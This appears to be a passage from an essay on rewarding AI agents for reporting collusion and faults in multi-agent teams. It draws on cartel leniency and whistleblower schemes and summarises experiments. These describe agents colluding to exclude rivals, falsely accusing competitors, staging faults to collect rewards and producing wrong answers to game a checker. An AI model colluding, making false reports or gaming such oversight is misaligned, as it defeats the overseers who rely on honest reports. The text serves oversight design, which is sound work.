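Competition authorities often spare the first member of a cartel that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the European truck cartel, whose members the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it about €1.2 billion. Other companies received smaller reductions, depending on when and how much they cooperated.

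In the clinic's team, full immunity means setting *r* equal to *sL*, so that a member neither loses nor gains by reporting. Waiting is risky because only the first to confess gets immunity. Under a copied reward, B loses 6 on average by staying silent if nobody else reports, and 8 if there is an even chance that C will report first.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission goes further and pays informants. In cases with sanctions above $1 million, it awards them 10–30% of the money it collects. Without a penalty, the clinic's range is 8–20% of the five members' total loss, whether the reward is divided or copied, so it partly overlaps with the Commission's. The upper limit of 20% is one member's share, and in a team of 20 it would be 5%. The Commission can exceed such limits because it investigates before it pays. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that paying informants a share of the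 fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

### Proposals for AI agents

For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues propose immunity for the first agent to report collusion and smaller benefits for later ones. A "bounty pool" could also reward agents for reporting suspicions that an overseer confirms. The researchers also propose using separate monitoring agents with no stake in the main reward, and replacing them from time to time. These are proposals, not experimental results, and the paper lists several ways they could fail. Agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, or punish those that report. A penalty may also do little to deter an agent that its developer can reset or copy.

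*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes letting other AI systems decide whether a report is true. Reporters would gain reputation if the others confirmed the report and lose it if they didn't. This would work poorly in a team with a pooled reward, because every judge would lose by confirming a true report. Zarov and colleagues found that their agents reported to humans less often as training went on, and they plan to test rewards for outside reporting.

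### Tests with AI agents

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of paid reporting. Ten simulated agents competed for tasks, and between two and five of them could collude to keep the others out. Each agent paid a deposit on joining. An agent that reported its partners received their deposits if the report proved true, but lost a second deposit if it didn't. Reports made after the collusion had done damage earned nothing, so an agent couldn't profit from colluding and then collect a reward for reporting it.

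Without a deposit, every model colluded. At the most predictable sampling setting, a deposit of 1,000, ten times the payment for a task, stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from colluding at all, while stopping DeepSeek-V3.2 took 2,000. Removing the reporters' anonymity at a deposit of 1,000 raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%, and removing the reward for reporting at a deposit of 500 raised GPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%. Agents that made false reports earned about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest ones.

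The results are encouraging, but the simulation made reports easy to verify, because the manager could see whether the accused agents then did what the report predicted. A manager couldn't check a report of a hidden fault in D's code this way. The agents also read about the payments in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would learn from the payments in training.

Agents can also use false reports against their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competing marketers, chatbots and fishing companies. Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned, in some cases because they had been trained on bad advice and insecure code. When any report was enough to remove its target, the agents trained this way falsely accused their rivals in the marketing and chatbot simulations. The system then removed good agents almost as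 fast as bad ones.

The same agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing simulation, where they all depended on one stock of fish. This fits the idea that a shared stake makes agents report more honestly, since removing a careful competitor does nothing to protect the fish. But agents instructed to win at all costs made many false reports even there.

Ye and Steinhardt also tried removing every agent whose report failed a check. This worked well against agents that constantly made false accusations, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. A reputation score was more reliable. Each agent starts at 2/3, and a false report lowers its score by more than a true one raises it. The penalty grows with each false report. For example, if the first false report counts three times as much as a true one, one true report would raise the starting score to 3/4, while one false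 report would lower it to 1/3 and a second to 1/6. A report from an agent with a low score no longer triggers a check by itself. The reputation score came first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Other experiments tested outside penalties for collusion instead of rewards for reporting it, with mixed results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated companies that divided markets among themselves. Automatic sanctions reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban alone had no reliable effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, an instruction not to collude lowered prices almost to cost. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that fines from an AI "warden" generally had little effect on prices.

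All three studies concern sellers, whose prices or quantities a regulator can measure. An overseer looking for D's fault has no such figure, so it needs reports from inside the team more than a regulator does.

### Mixing individual and team rewards

A designer can also set each agent's reward to *a* times the team's score plus *b* times its own module's score. The individual part gives a clearer learning signal and a record that can expose a defective member. The team part gives agents a reason to help each other and to care about faults in other modules.

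The right weight for each part depends on the work. If E can add either 6 passing tests in its own module or 10 in D's, helping D gives E a larger reward only when 10*a* > 6(*a* + *b*), which means the team's score must have more than 1.5 times the weight of E's own. The best balance may also change during training, as it did in Wang and colleagues' football experiment, where individual rewards helped most early on.

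Mixing team and individual scores also changes who is willing to report. Suppose the team's score has a weight of one half and an agent's own score a weight of 1. B then needs a reward of more than 2 points to report D's fault, compared with 4 under a fully copied reward. But D needs more than 6 to report it, because its own module's score falls as well. Mixing therefore lowers the reward needed for a teammate to report a fault but raises the reward needed for the agent responsible to confess, and that agent may be the only one that knows.

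Overman and Bayati offer a partial guarantee for mixed rewards. If the private part of each player's reward stays between −κ and κ at each step, an agent that gains by acting alone can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, almost as much as the penalty of 50 for a violation. The guarantee is therefore weak over long tasks, although agents with unequal private penalties still learned to avoid all violations in a small grid world.

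### Distrust and staged faults

Rewards for informants could make a team work less well. If D expects B to report its mistakes, it may stop showing B unfinished code, and the team will take longer to find faults that B could have caught early. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agents completed as many tasks with the reporting scheme as they did without collusion. But those agents didn't depend on each other's help, so the result is weak evidence about teams whose members do.

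Agents could also create faults to report them. *V1* (2026) warns of a similar risk when one model learns both to solve problems and to check solutions. If the model earns rewards for recognising wrong answers, it may start producing empty or obviously wrong ones.

A penalty for rejected reports doesn't stop an agent from staging a fault and reporting it, because the report is true. If B secretly adds a fault to D's module and reports it, B gains *r* − *sL*. To make this unprofitable, the reward *r* must stay below 2 if the team's reward is divided and below 10 if it is copied, however large the penalty. The much wider ranges in the last column of the table are safe only if logs show who introduced a fault and the overseer doesn't reward that agent for reporting it.

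B would then need an accomplice. If D adds the fault, B reports it and they share the proceeds, they gain if *r* exceeds their combined loss. That loss is 4 under a divided reward, 10 under individual rewards and 20 under a copied reward, so a copied reward is the hardest to exploit in this way.

The overseer can reduce distrust by paying informants only for faults that remain when the team hands over its work, which gives D time to accept help. It could also make informants' rewards unnecessary by deducting enough for the faults it finds itself, and then no member would profit from another's mistake. But if a report costs the team 10 and the overseer finds only one hidden fault in ten, the deduction has to exceed 100. Even if it pays informants, the overseer still has to find a fair number of faults without the team's help, because with the same rate of discovery and a deduction of 12, the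 range for *r* under a copied reward shrinks to between 8.8 and 10.
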